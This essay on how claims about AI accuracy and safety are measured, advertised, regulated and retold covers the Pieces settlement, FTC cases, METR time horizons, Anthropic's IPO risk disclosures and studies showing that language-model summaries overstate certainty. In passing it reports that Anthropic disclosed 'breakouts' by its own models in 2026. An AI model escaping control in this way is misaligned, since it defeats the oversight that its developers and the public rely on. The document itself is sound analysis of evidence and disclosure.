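To support "less than 1 per 100,000" at this level of confidence, Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 independent summaries, all fully checked and free of severe errors. One severe error would have raised the requirement to about 474,000. If a doctor took five minutes over each summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Five minutes is optimistic, because D Magazine reported that one summary could draw on as many as 6,000 pages.

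Pieces had enough summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the total at more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. But the first million came from about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each, and the software updated a summary every two minutes as new information arrived. If one version wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, the next could easily repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, where a patient's summaries are either all right or all wrong, a million summaries amount to 72,000 independent cases. Even if reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors would be 4.2 per 100,000, or 5.2 if they could spot only 80% of severe errors.

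Medical researchers have the same problem with drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing studies of side effects, gives "the drug was safe" as an example of a statement that needs care. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Pieces' true rate could still have been below 1 per 100,000, even if nobody had checked enough summaries to establish it.

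### What Texas required

The settlement imposed no fine, but whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It can instead hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. Pieces must also give customers documents describing the training data or models, the intended use, known limitations and the risk of injury from inaccurate output. These duties last five years, though Pieces may ask to end them after one.

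The agreement records that Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement to Becker's, a hospital trade publication, the company said it had accurately reported its hallucination rate and that the agreement raised no safety concerns about its products (Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*). It accused the Attorney General of misrepresenting the agreement and pointed out that the industry had no shared scale for rating how severe a hallucination in a hospital summary is.

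The last point is fair, but it supports the disclosures. Without a shared scale, "severe" means whatever the seller decides, so buyers need to see the definition. No court ruled on the rate, so the case shows what Texas was able to negotiate, not whether Pieces broke the law.

### When the FTC checks the number

US advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC can act against a company that lacks adequate evidence even if the claim might turn out to be true. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) notes that the FTC warned in 2023 guidance that a claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.

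Three of the FTC's cases turned on something that a tester could measure:

| Company | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado (2025) | 98% accuracy at telling AI-written text from human writing | 53% accuracy on general-purpose text |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Face recognition with no racial or gender bias | Error rates that differed by sex and region of birth in NIST's tests |
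| Evolv (2024) | Scanners that detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed weapons in schools, and many false alarms |

Workado's accuracy claim for its AI-text detector is the clearest case of distribution shift. The company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the underlying model was trained mainly on essays and scholarly papers, although Workado told customers it had used a wide range of material. The FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

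A magazine editor who ran the detector on 100 articles, ten of them written by AI, would easily see the difference. At 98% accuracy on both AI and human articles, it would flag about ten AI articles and two human ones. At 53%, it would flag about five AI articles and 42 human ones, so nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Workado did not admit wrongdoing. The order requires it to keep its test data and to send customers a letter, drafted by the FTC, in which it promises to make no more accuracy claims "unless we can prove them", as CyberScoop reports. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The training data would have been useful to disclose here, because a customer who knew that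 the model was trained on academic papers could have guessed that it would be less accurate on blog posts.

IntelliVision claimed "no bias", and showing that something is absent takes more evidence than showing that it is present. One clear difference in error rates between groups was enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the company would have had to name the groups and the kinds of error, and show that any remaining difference was too small to matter.

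Evolv's scanner had the same trade-off between catches and false alarms as the insured fraud detector, though its advertising promised many catches and few false alarms. In 2022, it missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. At a school with 1,000 students, that would mean stopping about 500 every morning.

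In its newest case over AI advertising, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in August 2026 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The dispute was about whether the service existed as described, so nobody had to decide how to measure an error rate.

### Four hours and 49 minutes

A number can also mislead people when its authors have published every condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

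$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon describes how much human labour the model can replace at a 50% success rate. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours, which METR (2026) listed among the common misreadings in a January note by one of the original study's main authors. When a model completes a task, it usually takes much less time than a person would.

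The model also fails at many tasks shorter than its horizon. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take 27 minutes. The curve through that point and the 50% horizon, with β at about 0.41, gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. A manager who assigned the model a hundred one-hour tasks should have expected about 29 failures, which someone would have had to find.

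METR complained in the same note that people overstate the precision of the estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top was about eleven times the bottom. It also found only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were making their progress. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would turn 4 hours 49 minutes into 3 hours 51 minutes, which is a small change compared with the interval but would look like a large step backwards to anyone who had seen only the headline figure.

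Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the tasks are contrived, that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and that the graph's influence shows how easily weak research can win over experts. The article acknowledges that METR had been open about the contrived tasks. METR has since enlarged the task set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but more tasks won't help a reader who mistakes the time a person needs for a task for the time the model spends on it.

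METR wasn't selling anything when it published its figure, but a company could turn that figure into a misleading advertisement by saying its coding agent "works on its own for five hours." Customers would probably think that they can leave the agent alone and that it will usually succeed, and METR's result supports neither belief. The company couldn't rely on METR's published caveats if its customers never saw them.

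### What companies tell investors

Securities law also covers half-truths. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US anti-fraud rule, a company may not misstate a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also may not omit a material fact if doing so makes its other statements misleading. The law is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue the company over a material error there without proving intent to deceive.

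Most enforcement over exaggerated AI claims, often called AI washing, has concerned simple falsehoods. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors the app used AI to complete purchases automatically when workers overseas were completing them by hand. Prosecutors put the true automation rate at effectively zero. A false automation rate, like a false detection rate, is easy to disprove if the records survive.

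Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, is much harder to test. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that its models might develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

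These are unusually frank things to tell potential investors. The State of AI, a news site, argues that they carry more weight than the company's earlier public warnings. Talking about danger used to pose little risk to Anthropic and helped its brand, but the company can be liable for what it tells investors.

But the warnings also protect the company, because a shareholder who loses money after a safety failure will find it harder to claim deception if the filing described that risk. They are also about harm to the business. The passage on safety measures, for example, lists regulatory intervention and damage to Anthropic's reputation, either of which could hurt its results. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the filing lists even the company's support for AI safety as a risk, because it could bring "political backlash".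 Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That would be useful, though securities law wasn't designed to produce one.

None of the quoted warnings includes a rate, a test or a threshold. A warning that something "could" happen is nearly always true, but it can mislead if the thing has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of possible security problems without mentioning a flaw it had already discovered. Anthropic had disclosed breakouts by its own models in the summer of 2026, so a warning about autonomous harm that treated such breakouts as hypothetical would carry a similar risk.

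Three weeks after the filing became public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The filing supports part of this criticism, since Anthropic concedes there that its safety measures may fall behind, and the dropped commitment is also on record. But there is no agreed test for a "safe company", so the critics' conclusion is as hard to check as a company's claim to be responsible. The statement would have been more useful to investors if it had named the safeguards a safe company would have.

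### Why a boast can be safer than a number

US courts call a vague boast "puffery" and rarely hold a seller liable for it, on the theory that reasonable people don't rely on it. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery when it stood alone. Courts often treat a company's general statements to investors about its integrity or high standards the same way. Anthropic's description of itself in the filing as "a deeply values-driven organization" would probably count as puffery too.

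A court can test a safety claim that includes a figure. Massey Energy, a US coal company, told investors about its low rate of injuries that made miners miss work. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders sued over its safety statements, and a judge let the case proceed. The case settled for $265 million.

Suppose two companies sell hospital summaries. One has never tested its product and writes "Patient safety is at the heart of everything we do". The other writes "We found no severe errors in 20,000 summaries, each read by two doctors in March". It also prints an upper limit of 15 severe errors per 100,000 summaries, calculated by the rule of three. A lawyer later shows that the doctors missed two severe errors. The observed rate is now 10 per 100,000, still under the printed limit, but "each read by two doctors" is less reassuring, and the company may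 have to defend itself. The first company's slogan contains nothing the lawyer could disprove, although a hospital would learn far more from the second company's statement.

A defender of the puffery rule can reply that the second company faces little legal risk. It reported what its doctors found and kept records, and the law requires reasonable evidence, not perfection. Authorities pursued Workado and Pieces over numbers they thought the companies couldn't support. Without the rule, judges would have to decide whether a company was sincere about patient safety. I find that persuasive as a defence of the rule, but a cautious legal department will still notice that a company doesn't have to back up a slogan in an audit.

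Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company. Evolv's "all weapons" claim contains no figure, but a single missed knife would prove it false. The FTC also considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so "highly accurate" can become a factual claim when it appears beside a table of test results. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company may be liable to investors even for a sincere opinion if it leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says "We believe our model is safe" could therefore be liable if it had run no safety evaluation, or had run one and ignored the result.

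Recent lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far states can go in challenging broader assurances. Eight states sued in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and that the company had deceived adults. OpenAI replied that it had already built in protections for children and would keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). In November, California's Attorney General accused it of misleading the public while developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of "deceptive safety claims". California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic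 risk.

Under the Texas settlement, Pieces must explain its definitions and methods only when it advertises a metric, so it could avoid that duty by deleting its numbers and calling the product "trusted by leading hospitals". It must also give customers documents about the product's limitations and risks, regardless of what it advertises. A regulator that wants buyers to see measurements would do better to build on this second duty, by requiring the seller to hand over its test results with their definitions, or to state that it has none.

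## Do caveats survive when others retell a finding?

Caveats often disappear before a journalist sees the finding. In British health research, a third or more of university press releases made stronger claims than the papers behind them, and most of the exaggerated news stories came from those releases. Caveats seem to survive better when they are part of the claim than when they are in a separate sentence, and readers understand "very likely" better with a number beside it. Language models that summarise or rewrite research often make it sound broader or more certain. Almost all of this evidence comes from health and climate communication, so it is weak evidence about statutes and contracts.

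### From paper to press release to news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper by giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or drawing a conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

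| Kind of exaggeration | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For claims about cause, the odds were about 4.3 (81% divided by 19%) after an exaggerated release and about 0.22 (18% divided by 82%) otherwise, a ratio of about 20.

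Of the 261 stories about correlational research, 92 came from exaggerated releases and 169 from the others. At the rates in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second made exaggerated claims about cause. So roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated stories came from a release that the university had already exaggerated.

This is a correlation, and the releases may not have caused all of the exaggeration in the news. A surprising result could lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. The real rates of exaggeration may also be higher, because Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the papers, some of which overstate their own results.

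Caveats followed a similar pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. About one release in seven contained a caveat. When a release had a caveat about causation, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

There is little sign that caveats reduce news coverage, though press officers might leave them out for fear that they do. In the combined data, 63% of releases with a caveat about cause got into the news, compared with 47% of those without. Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases that exaggerated a claim about cause got coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

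The main results have partly replicated. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015. For claims about cause, 82% of stories were exaggerated when the release was and 16% when it wasn't, almost the same as before. The result for animal research also replicated, but the one for advice did not. One reason may be that the definition of exaggerated advice was too broad. For example, if a paper linked chocolate to better health and a journalist warned readers not to eat too much, the warning counted as exaggeration.

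Bratton and colleagues again found no clear gain in coverage from exaggeration, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Press officers may therefore be partly right about what journalists like.

### The randomised trial

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether changing a press release changes the news. They randomly assigned 312 draft releases from nine UK press offices to four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could reject any suggestion. The team then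 examined 2,257 news stories.

| Outcome | With and without the suggestion (randomised) | With and without the wording in the final release (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News says whether the study can show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Release with a statement about cause gets coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

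Only the randomised comparison is an experiment, and its only statistically significant result was the small improvement in headlines. The larger differences in the last column are correlations, like those in the earlier studies.

The experiment was weak because the groups ended up too similar. Some press offices rejected the suggestions, while others had already written careful releases without help. About 40% of releases in the groups that got the suggested sentence contained a statement about cause, compared with 17% of the rest. If a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement when the release includes it, that 23-point gap would shrink to about five points in the news. The trial found a difference of that size but couldn't distinguish it from chance. For the same reason, it could have missed a modest loss of coverage.

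The trial also offers some evidence that caution survives better in the main claim than in a separate caveat. Among stories about observational studies, 64% made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it didn't, a difference of 30 points. A separate caveat appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in 1% otherwise, a difference of 19 points. A journalist can cut a sentence about limitations and still have a complete story, but has to rewrite the main claim to remove "may". For Larkspur, retellings would probably keep the condition more often if the claim were "refused 984 of 1,000 plainly worded requests" than if it were "98.4%" followed by a paragraph on disguised requests.

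Caveats in a limitations section may be especially easy to lose. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used classifiers to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and the news. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate those from limitations sections. Scientists may write more cautiously there, which would make an ordinary news sentence look strong by comparison.

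### "Likely" and "very likely"

A caveat can also be repeated word for word and still fail to convey what its author meant. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) include a table that defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether the table helps. They asked 223 volunteers, most of them students, to read sentences from the 2007 report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. For "very likely", 3% of readers without the table gave a range entirely within the official one, compared with 6% of those who saw the table and could reopen it with a click. For "likely", the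 figures were 8% and 16%. This is a strict test, since a reader who answered "85% to 95%" for "very likely" would fail. But the best estimates were also off, always toward 50%.

A larger experiment, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), put the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages and randomly assigned people to see either the words with a separate table or the words with numbers beside them. Agreement with the official meanings rose from 27% with the table to 40% with the numbers, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net. Because the assignment was random, the improvement can be attributed to the numbers. Still, most readers' interpretations didn't match the official definition even when they saw the numbers. Budescu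 suggested to the reporters that people's own views about the event had influenced their answers.

The IPCC's definitions of its probability terms may be part of the problem. Budescu's team also worked out new ranges from what Americans said the terms meant in daily use, then checked them against answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of those answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

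Experts also interpret "likely" differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One put it at 8 slopes in 100, perhaps because even that is a high risk for a skier. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. A company that copied "likely" from one organisation's report into its own would therefore need to copy the scale as well.

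### How papers about AI lose their limits

Many AI papers leave out conditions on their findings before anyone else retells them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers whose full text could be read, only 18.4% stated when the test took place. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on, compared with 2.2% in abstracts.

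In an invented example from the literature, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper that printed "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" would repeat the abstract fairly accurately. These papers mostly concern ability in a profession, so the rates may differ for safety research. But the same omissions would matter there, because a refusal rate with no date or model version can't be matched to the product on sale.

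No comparable count seems to exist for system cards or the policy papers that cite them, and the handful of available cases can't establish how often such caveats survive. In one case, OpenAI's chief executive dropped the words "cannot rule out" when he described GPT-5.3-Codex. In another, *Time* kept a similar qualifier for Claude Opus 4.

### When a language model writes the summary

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about particular patients into statements about a whole group, changed past tense to present, or turned descriptions into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions.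 The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

In one case, researchers had found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim that the drug was safe. Other changes counted as broadening were much milder, such as replacing "did not result in" with "does not increase", so the highest percentages somewhat overstate the problem.

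The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of medical articles than in summaries of the same articles by specialists writing for doctors. Those specialists set a high standard, which a university's marketing office might not have met.

The models in that study have since been replaced, but some newer ones have the same problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgements matched the consensus of human readers better than a typical reader's did. The models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them, and in 44% to 75% when asked to write for a newspaper. By the same measure, human journalists had changed it in about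 24%, though they weren't working under the same conditions. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Repeated paraphrasing made some claims sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

The two studies conflict on whether simple instructions help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, which cut the share of news rewrites that changed the level of certainty from 64% to 42%. Asking a model to preserve a specific property may work better than asking for accuracy in general, but the studies used different models and measured different things.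 They also disagree on whether making a model's output less random helps.

Models may also overstate findings because they rely on abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Models often have access only to the abstract when a paper is behind a paywall. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated sweeping, unqualified statements of results more highly than laypeople or scientists did, which might help explain why models write so many such statements.

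### How far this applies to statutes and contracts

No one seems to have run a study like these on statutes, insurance policies or contracts, and Belem and colleagues say legal text still needs to be tested. The health findings probably apply best to documents that people write quickly from someone else's summary, such as news stories, briefings for legislators and law firms' alerts. The machine studies tested something close to what happens when a legislative assistant asks a language model to summarise a system card.

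The findings apply less well to the statute itself. In SB 53, California's legislators chose a fixed compute threshold to give developers advance notice, and narrowed the incident rules after industry objections. Clearer wording in the original research would probably not have changed either decision.

The results on news coverage don't apply to advertising. A university apparently loses little by keeping a caveat, but a company that advertises "98% of plainly worded requests" could lose a sale to a rival that advertises "99% safe".

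When the parties to a contract agree on a definition of a probability word, a court will normally apply it, even if one of them forgot it. The definition is less help to people who act on the contract without a lawyer. If a supplier warns that disguised requests are "very likely" to get through, and defines that as above 90%, many of the buyer's staff will still assume the risk is lower.

A scientist's scale can also be stricter than a legal standard. US civil courts usually decide whether a claim is "more likely than not" to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* urges the IPCC to use that phrase routinely because of its importance in law. A safety researcher who reported only findings that were at least "likely" on the IPCC's scale (66% or higher) would leave out a harm with a 60% probability, although a civil court could treat it as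 proved.

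## How can a researcher write a claim that keeps its meaning?

Researchers can write a finding so that its conditions are hard to remove, even though they can't control how others retell it. Naming the exact system and putting the main condition in the same clause as the number helps most. Reporting standards and safety cases can improve the longer document behind the claim, though neither proves that a system is safe. The people who draft laws and contracts also need to be specific, because a carefully worded claim can't fix a contract that doesn't specify who runs the test. Careful wording also won't stop a company that wants to mislead people.

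### A procedure in seven steps

The invented test of Larkspur, a chat model, and Gatepost, its filter, shows how each step works.

1. Name the object and its version. A buyer can compare "Larkspur 3.2 with the Gatepost 1.4 filter, on default settings" with the product on sale. "Our model" could mean anything the company has released since.
2. Name the property in words that have no second legal meaning. The team counted refusals, so it should write "refused" and not "safe". It should also define a refusal, for example by counting partial help as a failure.
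3. Put the main condition inside the main sentence. For Larkspur, that is the plain wording of the requests, because disguising them is the most obvious way to get a different result. Journalists covering British health research kept caution in a main claim more often than they kept a separate caveat.
4. Give the count as well as the rate. A rate of 98.4% could come from 984 refusals in 1,000 requests or from 123 in 125. The larger test gives a 95% interval of 97.4% to 99.0%, and the smaller one 94.4% to 99.6%.
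5. State what nobody tested. "We did not test disguised requests" is better than "the system may be vulnerable to disguised requests", which an insurer could turn into an exclusion for a known weakness.
6. State what would make the claim lapse. It will always be true that the system refused 984 requests in March 2026, but that count becomes weaker evidence about the product as the product and its users change.
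7. State which uses the result does not support. Nobody can list every misuse, so the team should pick the likeliest. For Larkspur, these are a comparison with a rival and a guaranteed minimum in a contract.

Developers can say when a safety claim lapses by borrowing conditions from the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation at run time, a change in how people use the model, and near misses involving a similar model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

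A claim can become outdated even if the product stays the same. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU privacy regulators, recommends that organisations periodically recheck whether anonymised data is still anonymous, because methods of identifying people improve and more outside information becomes available. A refusal rate also becomes outdated as people find new ways to phrase a request. The Larkspur team should therefore set an end date for its claim as well as a list of changes.

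### Words with two meanings

Some technical words also describe a legal status or a promise. A lawyer or customer may read such a word that way even when the researcher meant it in its technical sense.

| Word | Technical sense | Legal or commercial sense | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Performance holds up under stated changes to the input | In the AI Act, resilient to errors and faults; in sales, sturdy in general | "Accuracy fell from 95% to 88% on images from a new scanner" |
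| Certified | A proof that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer | An authorised body has issued a certificate | "For 61 of 100 images, we proved that no change below this size alters the answer" |
| Guaranteed | A mathematical result holds if its assumptions do | A promise, with a remedy if it fails | "The range includes the true value at least 90% of the time if new cases come from the same source" |
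| Verified | A proof or program has checked a stated property | Somebody has confirmed that the claim is true | "A proof checker confirmed that version 2.1 never writes outside its folder" |
| Safe | No settled sense; often, the model refused test requests | Free of unreasonable danger; to customers, harmless | "Refused 984 of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests" |
| Explainable | Some method gives an account of the output | A person can understand the reasons and contest them | "SHAP ranked late payments first, compared with applicants who had narrowly passed" |
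| Autonomous | Completes a task in a test without human help | Needs no supervision | "Completed 30 of 50 tasks without human help, each within two hours" |

"Certified" is probably the most misleading of these. A robustness certificate in machine learning shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is right. An X-ray classifier that answered "healthy" for every patient would be certified as fully robust on every image, because no alteration could change its answer. The certificate also doesn't require an outside body to have examined the model.

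Laws may treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which further complicates the word "autonomous". In the text AGORA reproduces, California's SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". A lawyer could therefore describe almost any model as having some autonomy, while a customer may think the word means that nobody has to watch it.

Regulators sometimes restrict such words. In its draft, the EDPB tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Researchers can't avoid every word in the table, since a paper on certified robustness has to use that term. But they can define the terms they need at first use and put the measured result in the abstract.

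### The Larkspur result at three lengths

A single sentence suits an abstract, a press release or an advertisement:

> Of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests in typed English, Larkspur 3.2 and Gatepost 1.4 together refused 984 in March 2026.

A paragraph suits the summary of a safety report:

> In March 2026, we sent 1,000 harmful requests to Larkspur 3.2 with the Gatepost 1.4 filter, on default settings. We drew the requests at random from a pool we had written, and each was a single, plainly worded message in typed English. The combination refused 984 of these plainly worded requests (98.4%; 95% confidence interval 97.4% to 99.0%). Two trained readers judged each reply and counted partial help as a failure. We did not test disguised requests, other languages, longer conversations or either component alone. The result does not support a comparison with other products or a guaranteed minimum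 in a contract. It expires as evidence about the current product when either component or its settings change, or on 30 September 2026, whichever comes first.

A table suits a contract annex or an insurer's file, where somebody will look up one item at a time:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Larkspur 3.2 with Gatepost 1.4, default settings |
| Property | Refusal; partial help counts as a failure |
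| Test | 1,000 random requests from the team's pool; two trained readers |
| Conditions | March 2026; typed English; plainly worded; one message at a time |
| Result | 984 refusals (98.4%); 95% interval 97.4% to 99.0% for similar requests |
| Not tested | Disguised requests, other languages, longer conversations, either component alone |
| Lapses | When a component or setting changes, or on 30 September 2026 |
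| Withdrawn if | A repeat with 1,000 fresh requests from the pool gives fewer than 970 refusals |
| Not for | Comparing products; setting a contractual minimum |

The figure of 970 allows for chance variation. If the true refusal rate were 98.4%, a repeat would fall below 970 less than once in 1,000 tries. A result that low would therefore be good evidence that the original estimate was too high or that something had changed.

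### The deletion test

Other people will shorten even the one-sentence version, so the team should try shortening it first. The test is to delete one piece at a time and ask whether the rest is false. An ordinary first draft might read:

> In March 2026, Larkspur 3.2 with the Gatepost 1.4 filter refused 984 of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests in typed English.

| Deleted words | Is the rest false? | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
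|---|---|---|
| "In March 2026" | No | The result is recent |
| "3.2" and "1.4" | No | It applies to every version |
| "with the Gatepost 1.4 filter" | Yes, if the filter stopped anything that Larkspur would have answered | The model does this alone |
| "984 of 1,000" | Yes, because 16 requests got through | The system refuses all such requests |
| "plainly worded" | No | It refuses disguised requests just as often |
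| "in typed English" | No | It works as well in French |

Deleting "plainly worded" leaves a true sentence but removes the most important condition. The team should therefore check not only whether the edited sentence is true, but also whether it would lead a reader to expect something the team didn't find.

The one-sentence version above has an unusual word order for this reason. If an editor cuts Gatepost, the word "together" no longer makes sense, and if the whole opening phrase is cut, readers will wonder how many requests "refused 984" is out of. An editor could still remove "plainly worded" and leave a sentence that seems complete. The team could make that less likely by naming its question set after the main limit, such as "Plain English Requests", so that anyone who cites the test by name repeats the limit.

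The same check works on each sentence of the paragraph, because people often quote just one. That is why the sentence with the 984 refusals repeats "plainly worded" from the sentence before it.

### What a reporting standard adds

STREAM, the checklist for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, has 28 criteria, which include how a test relates to a threat and how its results are interpreted. McCaslin and colleagues give a report half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, the minimum for explaining what scores mean is to state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges and say whether the developer chose them before running the test.

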